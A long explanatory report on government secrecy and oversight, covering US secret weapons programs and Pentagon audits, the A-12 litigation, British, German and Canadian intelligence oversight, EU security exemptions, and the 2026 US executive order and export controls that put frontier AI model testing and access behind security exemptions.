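The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive weapons work in special access programs, which limit information more strictly than an ordinary Secret or Top Secret marking. An account in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, traces the category to a 1972 order that permitted "special requirements" for access. The department acknowledges that some of these programs exist and keeps only their details secret, but it keeps even the existence of others secret. According to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the F-117 stealth fighter and the B-2 stealth bomber started as unacknowledged programs.

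The law requires the Defense Department to report on its secret weapons programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress, and to wait thirty days after notifying them before starting a new one. The secretary can waive the normal report when including a program would harm national security, and then only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive the information. They cannot hold a hearing on the program or ask most of their colleagues for help, much as Senator Rockefeller could not consult his staff about warrantless surveillance.

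When the B-2 stealth bomber was a secret program, about 50 members of Congress knew something about particular secret programs, and only a handful of members and staff had broad access to the secret budget, according to *The dark secret of black budget*, an article from that period. In 1989 the Air Force disclosed the B-2's full price, about $70 billion for 132 aircraft. It eventually bought 21, in large part because the Cold War ended, but Congress as a whole could not debate the price until it was disclosed.

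### Nine failed audits

A financial audit tests whether an organization can support the figures in its accounts. Congress has required such accounts from federal agencies since 1990, but the first audit of the whole Department of Defense took place in 2018. The department has failed every year since, and its inspector general reported the ninth failure on November 16, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

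The department fails its audits because it cannot give auditors enough reliable evidence to form an opinion. This result, called a disclaimer, is not a finding of theft. In its summary of the 2025 audit, the department's Office of Inspector General (2026) listed 26 material weaknesses, which are faults serious enough to raise the risk that errors go undetected.

The department has made some progress, with 14 of its 25 separately audited units passing in fiscal 2026, up from 11 a year earlier. These units hold 56% of its assets and 86% of its liabilities. The liabilities figure has little to do with weapons, since much of what the department owes is pensions and health care for retired service members. One of the units that passed for the first time was a retiree health fund.

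Secrecy does not seem to be the main cause of the Defense Department's audit failures. The department runs about 149 financial systems, some on code written fifty years ago, and GAO has kept the department's financial management on its list of high-risk programs since 1995. Congress requires a clean audit opinion for fiscal 2028. The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, calls passing "a time problem" and says that AI tools let auditors test more data.

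Even with a clean audit opinion, secret spending would remain obscure to the public. Statement 56, a federal accounting standard adopted in 2018, lets agencies alter their published financial statements to protect classified information. They can move amounts from one agency's accounts to another's, and classified interpretations of the standard may allow them to change the totals. Auditors with clearances can examine the real figures, but the public cannot tell whether an agency has changed the published ones.

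### The A-12 and the defense nobody could hear

In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth attack aircraft, the A-12, under a fixed-price contract in a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was in reasonable shape. Weeks later the companies disclosed that the first flight would be late and that costs would exceed the contract price by more than they could absorb. A Navy inquiry that year found that cost data had indicated a serious overrun before Cheney testified, but that he had not heard the warnings. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before the Navy had received any aircraft.

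Steven Kosiak, a defense budget analyst, told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that reduced oversight had led to failures such as the A-12. That is part of the explanation, but some officials did have the evidence. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, describes the Pentagon office where he worked, which made its own assessments of contractors' cost data. The office often spotted problems before the military services identified or revealed them, but managers did not always act on the data. In the A-12's case, officials had the warning, and secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice that they were ignoring it.

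The Navy declared the companies in default and demanded the return of $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted. The companies sued in 1991. Chesney (2011) explains in *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision* that they claimed to have fallen behind only because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth from earlier projects. If that was true, the default was at least partly the government's fault.

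To test the claim, the companies' lawyers had to question officials about the F-117 and the B-2. Some of the answers revealed military secrets to people without the necessary clearance. The Air Force then claimed the state secrets privilege, and the trial judge stopped the inquiry. He later awarded the companies $1.2 billion, but an appeals court reversed him and eventually upheld the default.

In May 2011 the Supreme Court threw out that result as well, in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that when secrecy prevents a court from hearing a plausible defense to a claim of breach, neither side can win and the court should leave the parties where it found them. The government had paid $2.7 billion and the companies had spent $3.88 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Dispenses ‘Rough Equity’ in Ruling on State Secrets*.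 Scalia conceded that the outcome "produces rough, very rough, equity".

In *Reynolds*, the Air Force won the widows' case by withholding the evidence, but here the government's own claim for $1.35 billion failed because the evidence was secret. That gives officials some reason not to claim the privilege lightly when they want to collect money. The secrecy also kept the courts from deciding who was at fault. The companies settled in January 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, by providing about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

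### Contracts without competition

An agency cannot use the security exception to competitive bidding merely because the work is classified, and it must still invite offers from as many companies as practicable. (Separate laws let officials exclude a supplier as a security risk, as the department did with Anthropic in 2026.)

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2012) is a detailed public study of the national security exception. The Department of Defense reported spending about $13 billion under the exception between fiscal 2007 and 2010, and the Air Force accounted for nearly three-quarters of that. The government received only one offer for 84% of the money the Army, Navy and Air Force spent this way. Nearly all of the Air Force's spending had one offer, while about 80% of the Army's had more than one.

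Of 27 military contracts that GAO examined, 22 relied on a class justification, a single document that justifies limiting competition for many contracts. One of these let the Air Force spend about $8.7 billion over seven years. It named about 40 companies, but officials typically decided that only one of them could do a given job. Every justification met the legal requirements, although 12 of the 27 files contained no record that officials had looked for other suppliers. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of whether more competition was possible.

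Contracting officials said competition was limited because few companies could meet the security requirements, the existing supplier often owned the technical drawings, and the government's public website for advertising contracts could not carry classified requests. Of 14 follow-on contracts in the sample, 12 went to the company that already had the work.

Contracting figures from two intelligence agencies suggest that secrecy need not prevent competition. The NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, used the national security exception for all or nearly all of their contracts. In each of the four years, the NSA reported awarding between 60% and 69% of its contract spending competitively, and the satellite office reported between 27% and 66%. Both had secure databases where companies could find and bid for contracts. GAO lacked the access to check either agency's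 figures.

GAO studied how officials used the exception and how much competition they obtained, but not whether the government paid more as a result. It may have, because a single bidder has less reason to lower its price. Secrecy accounts for only a small share of the department's uncompetitive buying. Over the same four years, the department spent about $449 billion on contracts for which officials said only one supplier could meet the need, 34 times the amount it spent under the security exception. The true gap is smaller by an unknown amount because special access programs and some intelligence agencies generally did not report their contracts to the public database.

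### The office that tests weapons

An audit can account for all of a program's spending without showing whether the weapon works. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate must confirm the director, who reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must report whether realistic tests were adequate and whether the weapon was effective. The director cannot block production, so the office's influence depends on others reading its reports. If a report is classified, the law also requires an unclassified version.

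In a memo released on May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He called some of its functions redundant and said they slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported.

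Sources differ on how large the office was before the cut. A letter from members of the two armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for a reduction from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions before the memo, 30 after it, and 45 in January 2026, after the department had restored some.

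The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributed the drop to several factors, not only the staff cuts. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programs, including some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months because the memo had ended the contract with the institute that managed it. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but concluded that it had reduced the office's ability to oversee tests.

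The effect on secret programs is harder to see. Staff have less access to the secure rooms where they must do classified work. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee every classified program, and GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should. The law also does not explicitly require the office to oversee every project on a fast-track route that the department uses to develop weapons within five years. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 projects on that route were on the office's list, and GAO raised the concern that the services might be using the route to avoid realistic testing.

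Congress ordered the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the report had not arrived by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By July 31 the office's past annual reports had disappeared from its website. They were all unclassified, so secrecy cannot explain their removal.

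### Do secret programs cost more?

Defenders of secret programs can point out that programs with little secrecy also go wrong. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 46 of the 72 major programs with cost data reported increases over the past year, totaling $122 billion. Some of that money is for larger orders, such as additional aircraft carriers, rather than overruns. The average major program is now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable version. The Air Force spent over 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it.

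Secret programs have a mixed record. *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* (2009), from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, counts the F-117, the B-2 and the SR-71 spy plane among the successes. It also describes a spy-satellite project that the government partly canceled in 2005, at a reported loss of $4 billion. Some officials have argued that secret programs are more efficient because small teams face fewer reviews. Smith, Shulman and Leonard examined this claim for the research organization RAND in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (1996). They concluded that other programs were unlikely to fully reproduce the F-117's special circumstances. The F-117's success is therefore weak evidence that secrecy itself saves money.

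GAO's figures cannot settle the question because they leave out classified programs, which account for a substantial part of military spending. The legal definition of a major program also excludes highly sensitive classified ones. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* (Lorell, Payne and Mehta 2017) suggests that building a weapon in stages can reduce the complexity and risk behind later cost increases. But the Defense Department tends to classify its most novel technology, which is also the hardest to build. A simple comparison of secret and open programs would therefore attribute some of the costs of complexity to secrecy.

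These public data do not separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers with clearances would have to match secret and open programs of similar novelty, then compare each program's first cost estimate with its final cost after adjusting for changes in the number of units ordered. They could publish the averages without identifying any program.

There is better evidence that secrecy delays warnings. GAO reported in May 2024 that the design of the Navy's new frigate was unstable, and 18 months later the Navy cut the order from 20 ships to two. The warning did not save the program, but legislators, taxpayers and rival shipbuilders could read it while most of the ships were unbuilt. The equivalent warning about the secret A-12 program in 1990 stayed inside the Pentagon until the companies disclosed the overrun.

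## Have other democracies kept outside scrutiny of secret programs?

Britain, Germany and Canada also run secret surveillance programs and share much of the intelligence with the United States, but they have given outsiders some powers that American overseers lack. A British court can try a damages claim on secret evidence, a German council can stop foreign surveillance before it starts, and a Canadian agency can follow a file from one department to another. Much of the American pattern therefore comes from choices by Congress and the courts. But none of the three countries has a reliable way to catch an agency that gives its overseers false information.

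### Trying a case on secret evidence

In 2010 the British government paid settlements to former Guantánamo prisoners who accused its intelligence services of complicity in their mistreatment. It said it could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The next year the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not show its evidence to the judge alone unless Parliament authorized it, which Parliament did in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

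Under the act, the judge reads the sensitive evidence in a closed hearing. The other side has to leave, but a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, stays to argue its case. If the judge decides the government should disclose a document, the government can still refuse, but the judge may then order it to drop or concede the point. This resembles the rule Judge Maris proposed in *Reynolds*.

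The procedure disadvantages the excluded person most. Once special advocates have seen the secret material, they cannot discuss the case with their client without the court's permission. A client who could have shown that a witness was mistaken may never learn what the witness said. In 2012 most of the special advocates told the government that the procedure was inherently unfair. Since 2009, people whose liberty is at stake have had a right to learn enough of the case to answer it, but people suing for damages do not always have that right.

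Plaintiffs in Britain can still get further than in an American court. In 2004 the CIA flew Abdul Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and his pregnant wife to Tripoli with help from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The Supreme Court let their lawsuit go ahead in 2017, and the government apologized in 2018. The crucial papers had come from an abandoned Libyan government office in 2011. Four years earlier, Parliament's intelligence oversight committee had reported no evidence of British complicity in such operations.

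### Complaining without proof of surveillance

The Americans who challenged Section 702 in *Clapper* lost because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, created in 2000, accepts complaints from people who only suspect surveillance. It can make the agencies search their files, and it can quash warrants, order the deletion of data and award compensation. The law appeared to forbid any other court to question the tribunal's decisions, but in 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that ordinary judges could still correct its legal errors.

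The tribunal first ruled against the intelligence agencies in February 2015, after the Snowden leaks. In 2016 it found that they had unlawfully collected phone and internet records in bulk for more than a decade, under rules the public could not know about. In December 2024 it upheld claims from two journalists, quashing an authorization under which police in Northern Ireland had watched them and awarding them £4,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *PSNI and Met police unlawfully spied on two journalists, tribunal finds* (2024).

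In July 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had acted unlawfully and disproportionately when it obtained the phone records of Vincent Kearney, a former BBC correspondent, in 2006 and 2009. In *BBC & Kearney and Moore v PSNI and Others* (2026), the judges held that the state had to prove the intrusion was justified, and they refused MI5's late request to submit new evidence. The Irish Examiner's *'A tremendous victory for journalism'* reported that Kearney received £10,000 each from MI5 and the police, and that he said MI5 had never before had to pay damages to a journalist.

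An American court would probably have dismissed Kearney's claim. But he sued only in 2024, after another case before the tribunal happened to reveal the intrusion. The tribunal depends on complaints, and people who don't suspect they were targeted have no reason to complain.

In December 2014 the tribunal also held that bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, was lawful in principle. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept in bulk but found three faults in the British rules. A minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior approval inside the agency. The court did not require the applicants to prove that GCHQ had read their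 messages. It ruled nearly eight years after the first applicants brought their case, and by then Parliament had replaced the law.

### Approval before surveillance starts

The replacement was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The most intrusive warrants require a minister's signature and then the approval of a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner. The commissioners' office, IPCO, also inspects the agencies. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorizations of all kinds in 2023 and few refusals by the commissioners. As with the American surveillance court, the refusal rate is poor evidence of whether the scrutiny is effective.

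The commissioners can judge a warrant only on what the agency tells them. In 2019 MI5 admitted to IPCO that it had kept intercepted data on systems without the safeguards the law required. Its managers had known of the problem for years, while ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully since late 2014, but it declined to quash the warrants.

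A more serious failure concerned an MI5 informant known as Agent X, whom the BBC accused of abusing two partners. In 2022 the attorney general went to court to stop the BBC from naming him. A senior MI5 officer testified that the service had kept to its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying that X worked for it. But its head of communications had told the BBC's reporter in June 2020 that X was an agent. According to the Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025), the false statement misled the special advocates, the High Court, the tribunal and the commissioner. It was exposed only because the reporter later found his notes and recordings.

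IPCO caught part of the problem in its 2022 inspection, which found significant failings in how MI5 had handled X as an agent, and it required immediate changes. But IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes serious and systemic failures, and reports that MI5 twice wrongly assured IPCO that it had kept to the policy. All four overseers had relied on MI5 for the same fact, so four gave little more protection than one would have.

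MI5's own inquiries concluded that nobody had meant to mislead the court, but the judges found those inquiries too flawed to rely on. The Centre for Women's Justice, whose lawyers acted for one of the women, reports in *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025) that the tribunal's president has since called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies are telling the truth. Inspections are a better remedy than another layer of approval, because inspectors would look at the files directly.

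### Germany's council with binding powers

In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court let the government withhold from a parliamentary inquiry a list of search terms that the NSA had supplied to the BND, the German foreign intelligence service. The court gave secrecy agreements with the United States more weight than the legislators' wish to see the list.

In May 2020 the same court limited what such agreements could block, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists against the BND's interception abroad. It ruled that the constitution's protection of private communications binds the BND even when the agency listens to foreigners in other countries. It required continuous independent oversight by a body with judicial powers, and said that promises of secrecy to foreign partners must not obstruct that oversight.

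Germany set up the Independent Control Council in 2022. A parliamentary committee elects six senior jurists to twelve-year terms on a panel that reviews strategic surveillance orders before they take effect. Orders the panel rejects lapse. Unlike the American surveillance court, the panel must also consider foreigners' rights. The council works in secret, so outsiders know little about what it has found.

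The BND has also cited the council's role to refuse another overseer access. Germany's data protection commissioner asked to see the orders behind one of the BND's files, and the service replied that only the council could review them, according to a March 2026 ruling published by Omnilex (2026), a legal database. The commissioner sued, and the Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner may object to such a refusal but has no right to enforce access in court, heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reported. The court did not decide which body was responsible for the orders. Having a specialist overseer can thus narrow scrutiny if agencies treat it as the only one.

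Germany's cabinet adopted a broad intelligence reform in August 2026, including the council's first separate statute, according to Grosswald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* (2026). Schantz (2026) noted in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, an assessment for a civil liberties group, that the draft ran to 707 pages. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German branch of Reporters Without Borders, complained that the ministry gave outside groups ten days to comment on it.

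### Following a file across departments in Canada

The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, exposed a gap in Canada's intelligence oversight. In 2002, after Canadian police gave American officials inaccurate information about him, the United States sent him to Syria, where jailers tortured him. Canada's main intelligence reviewer could not examine the police's role because its authority covered only the security service, CSIS. A judicial inquiry cleared Arar in 2006, and the government paid him C$10.5 million. An American appeals court dismissed his suit against US officials, partly because a trial would have involved classified information.

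The inquiry recommended that reviewers be able to follow information shared between agencies. Since 2019, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has been able to examine national security work in any federal department. It is legally entitled to see classified records and legal advice, but not confidential cabinet papers.

The review agency's power to look beyond CSIS has proved useful. In 2020 a federal judge found that CSIS had failed to tell the court that some evidence in its warrant applications probably came from illegal activity, such as payments to people involved in terrorism. The agency then examined both CSIS and the Department of Justice lawyers who had prepared the applications, and in 2022 it reported problems at both. A reviewer confined to CSIS could not have examined the lawyers' role. In 2024 the agency also traced how intelligence on Chinese interference had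 moved through the government, and found that a senior official had kept one CSIS paper from the prime minister.

The review agency cannot order anyone to act on its findings. In its early years, it complained of slow and limited access at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's equivalent of the NSA. A separate official, the intelligence commissioner, is a retired judge who must approve certain surveillance and cybersecurity authorizations before they take effect, and has sometimes approved them only in part.

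### Who controls the British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates after consulting the leader of the opposition. The committee routinely reads classified material. The prime minister must clear its reports before publication, and asterisks mark removed text.

The committee can find a great deal when ministers cooperate. In 2018 it reported 232 cases after 2001 in which British officers kept sending questions or intelligence to allies they knew or suspected were mistreating prisoners. It ended the inquiry early because Prime Minister Theresa May would not let it question the officers involved. In 2019 Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russian interference before a general election, and it came out the following July. The committee completed its report on Iran in November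 2023, but it came out in July 2025, after security checks and another election.

The committee's staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), ministers agreed in 2013 that this arrangement was untenable and promised safeguards, which officials later ignored. The Cabinet Office cut the committee's budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million and its posts from 15.1 to nine, although the organizations the committee oversees now spend £3 billion a year more than in 2014. At times the committee could not carry out its legal duties.

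Its remit also shrank in practice. A 2013 memorandum lists the organizations it oversees, and successive governments have not updated the list. Since 2018 they have moved security work into other departments, including those for trade and education. The committees that oversee those departments cannot routinely handle secret files.

Relations have improved since then. In July 2025 the prime minister met the Intelligence and Security Committee for the first time in over ten years, according to its *Press Notice* (2025). Jarvis (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the committee's requested budget and staff and was reviewing the memorandum. In November, Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, wrote that it would refer any security redactions in papers about the former ambassador Peter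 Mandelson to the committee. Ministers who redact documents that Parliament has demanded must therefore justify the cuts to legislators who can read the originals.

The Ministry of Defence bypassed this kind of check after an official leaked the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans, many of whom feared Taliban reprisals. From September 2023 to July 2025, a court order banned reporting of the leak and of the order itself, and ministers did not tell the committee. The order was meant to protect the Afghans, but a government review in 2025 concluded that being on the list was unlikely by itself to make someone a target. The House of Commons Defence Committee said "prolonged secrecy" and weak accountability made the failure worse, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

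Parliament may also get a closer view of nuclear weapons spending. The Defence Nuclear Enterprise (2026), which runs the weapons program, announced in June that the government would seek a new House of Commons committee to examine it.

### What EU law leaves to governments

The EU's treaties leave national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention contain similar limits. Governments argued that the treaty clause put all security surveillance beyond EU law. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in October 2020 in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned British, French and Belgian rules that made telecommunications companies keep or hand over customers' data.

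The court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it orders companies to do. If an agency taps a cable with its own equipment, EU privacy law does not apply, though national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still do. If a law makes a company store or deliver data, the company is processing that data, so EU privacy law applies even when the purpose is security. A government may order companies to keep everyone's data only while it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security. The order must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and issue a binding decision.

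The rulings had less practical effect than seemed likely at first. In July 2021 the British tribunal declared the old collection power unlawful, but Parliament had already replaced it. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down the country's data law, but France's highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat was serious enough to keep general data retention, and the government has since renewed its one-year order repeatedly. France did have to strengthen its review. If the prime minister wants to overrule the commission that examines surveillance requests, a judge must now decide the matter.

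### Buying arms without a public tender

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government exempt arms production and trade from EU rules, including those on open tenders, when its essential security interests require it. The government does not need permission, and it may also withhold information whose disclosure it considers harmful to those interests. If the European Commission suspects abuse, it can take the government to the Court of Justice, which can hear the dispute in private.

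The European Court of Justice has made governments prove their claims that security justifies an exemption. For decades, Italy had bought Agusta helicopters without a tender for its military, police, coast guard and fire service. It argued that the aircraft might serve military purposes. In 2008 the court ruled that a possible military use did not justify skipping a tender, and that Italy had not shown why a tender could not keep sensitive details confidential. In 2018 it rejected a similar claim from Austria, which had cited security to justify having one company print its passports.

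Few cases reach the court, and nobody publishes a full count of how often governments use the article. A 2009 directive created special tender rules for defense, partly to make the exemption less necessary. In a 2016 evaluation, the Commission counted about €31 billion in contracts under those rules between 2011 and 2015. EU governments spent roughly €35 billion a year on military equipment and research over those years, so perhaps a fifth of the money was spent under the directive. The two figures do not cover exactly the same purchases, and joint projects and sales between governments account for part of the gap. The Commission still concluded that governments were buying many of their largest and most complex weapons outside the rules.

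## How much of frontier AI already lies behind security exemptions?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop. By December 2026 the US government was keeping most of its dealings with these models secret, including how it tested them before release and which customers could use them early. Anyone could still test the models companies sold to the public. Most of the secrecy comes from two documents the White House issued in June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers military and intelligence uses.

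| What is exempt | Whose scrutiny it limits | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| The government's cyber tests and the score that triggers review | The public, and developers unless officials share the results | Executive Order 14409, section 3(a) |
| The review framework and the list of early users | Journalists, researchers and most developers | Freedom of Information Act, Exemptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Export restrictions on a model | Courts, except on constitutional and a few other claims | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
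| AI in military and intelligence systems | Officials who enforce the civilian rules on federal AI | Budget office memo M-25-21 and NSPM-11 |
| AI used only for military, defense or security purposes | EU and national AI regulators | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) |
| AI activities that protect national security, and all defense matters | The treaty's reporting system | Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 |

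### What the executive order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, sixty days to develop a classified benchmark to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

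A company may therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, and the order gives it no way to appeal. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label creates no duty by itself, so its importance depends on what else the government does to a company that refuses to cooperate. The label is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

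Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also help the government choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long this limited release may last before the public gets the model.

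An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing because he feared it would slow American companies down. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies cooperate without delaying their launches. That may be too optimistic, since the order does not say when the period begins.

Section 3(c) states that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. But the disclaimer limits only section 3, and ten days later the government used one of its other powers over technology.

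The order does not require any reporting to Congress or the public, so agencies need not reveal how many models they have reviewed, how long the reviews took or what they decided. By contrast, the defense secretary must tell the leaders of four congressional committees about even the most secret weapons programs. The NSA must still keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, but it is unclear whether testing a company's product counts as one.

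### The unpublished framework

The finished framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Constantin reported that it was not classified when officials announced it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. On October 30 the government replied that releasing it could cause "grave damage" to national security and cited Exemption 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

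Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Officials may have classified the document after August, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official directs it. Or the August description may have been wrong. In either case, three of the companies that the framework affects had read a version of the text, while their smaller competitors could not see it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

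The government also withheld 28 messages, 27 of them emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, about five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving users before they had settled the rules. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), roughly 100 organizations had access by early August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access lets a bank or utility use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

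Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

The framework does not apply to open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), this excludes the strongest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A 30-day preview would make little sense for a foreign company unwilling to cooperate. The most secretive part of American AI policy therefore applies to models whose inner workings outsiders already cannot inspect.

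### The order that shut off Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave about 150 organizations early access so they could fix the flaws first. In the second week of June it released Fable 5, a public version with additional safeguards. On June 12, days after that release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and the public lost access to Fable for nineteen days.

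The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model. Under export rules, releasing technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A company that does not check its users' citizenship could obey such a ban only by blocking everyone, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

The department controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that law is the likely basis for the order. Its regulations let officials tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a license, and the letter takes effect without prior public notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access but does not give a legal basis.

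The legal argument was open to challenge, because the department had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not by itself subject to its export rules. People who use Fable through a website never receive a copy of the model. But the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court, so Anthropic could not have asked a judge to decide whether the evidence justified the order, as a drug company could if a regulator withdrew its product. It could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, as Daniel Bernstein argued about the rules restricting his encryption program, or that the department had plainly exceeded its powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, and no court has settled whether running an AI model for customers is a form of speech. The shutdown also ended before a lawsuit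 would probably have got far.

Customers had no warning. De Mooy points out that universities, hospitals and banks discovered that the government could cut off an important supplier without publishing criteria or a way to get the service restored. The public explanation gave little detail beyond security concerns. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. He thought the government had overreacted to a risk it should have prepared for.

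On June 26 OpenAI announced that it was releasing its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company can treat a government request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic, though it concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system a de facto preapproval regime. Two cases in one month are a small sample, and OpenAI waited less than two weeks. Still, both companies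 held back finished products because officials asked or ordered them to, and neither had a published standard to meet.

### The civilian testers

The government already had a civilian office for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to NIST, the standards body that had relied too heavily on the NSA for its cryptography. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 made it the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The June order put the NSA in charge of the benchmark and left NIST with a consulting role.

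A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

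In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials had also asked the center to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the government had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

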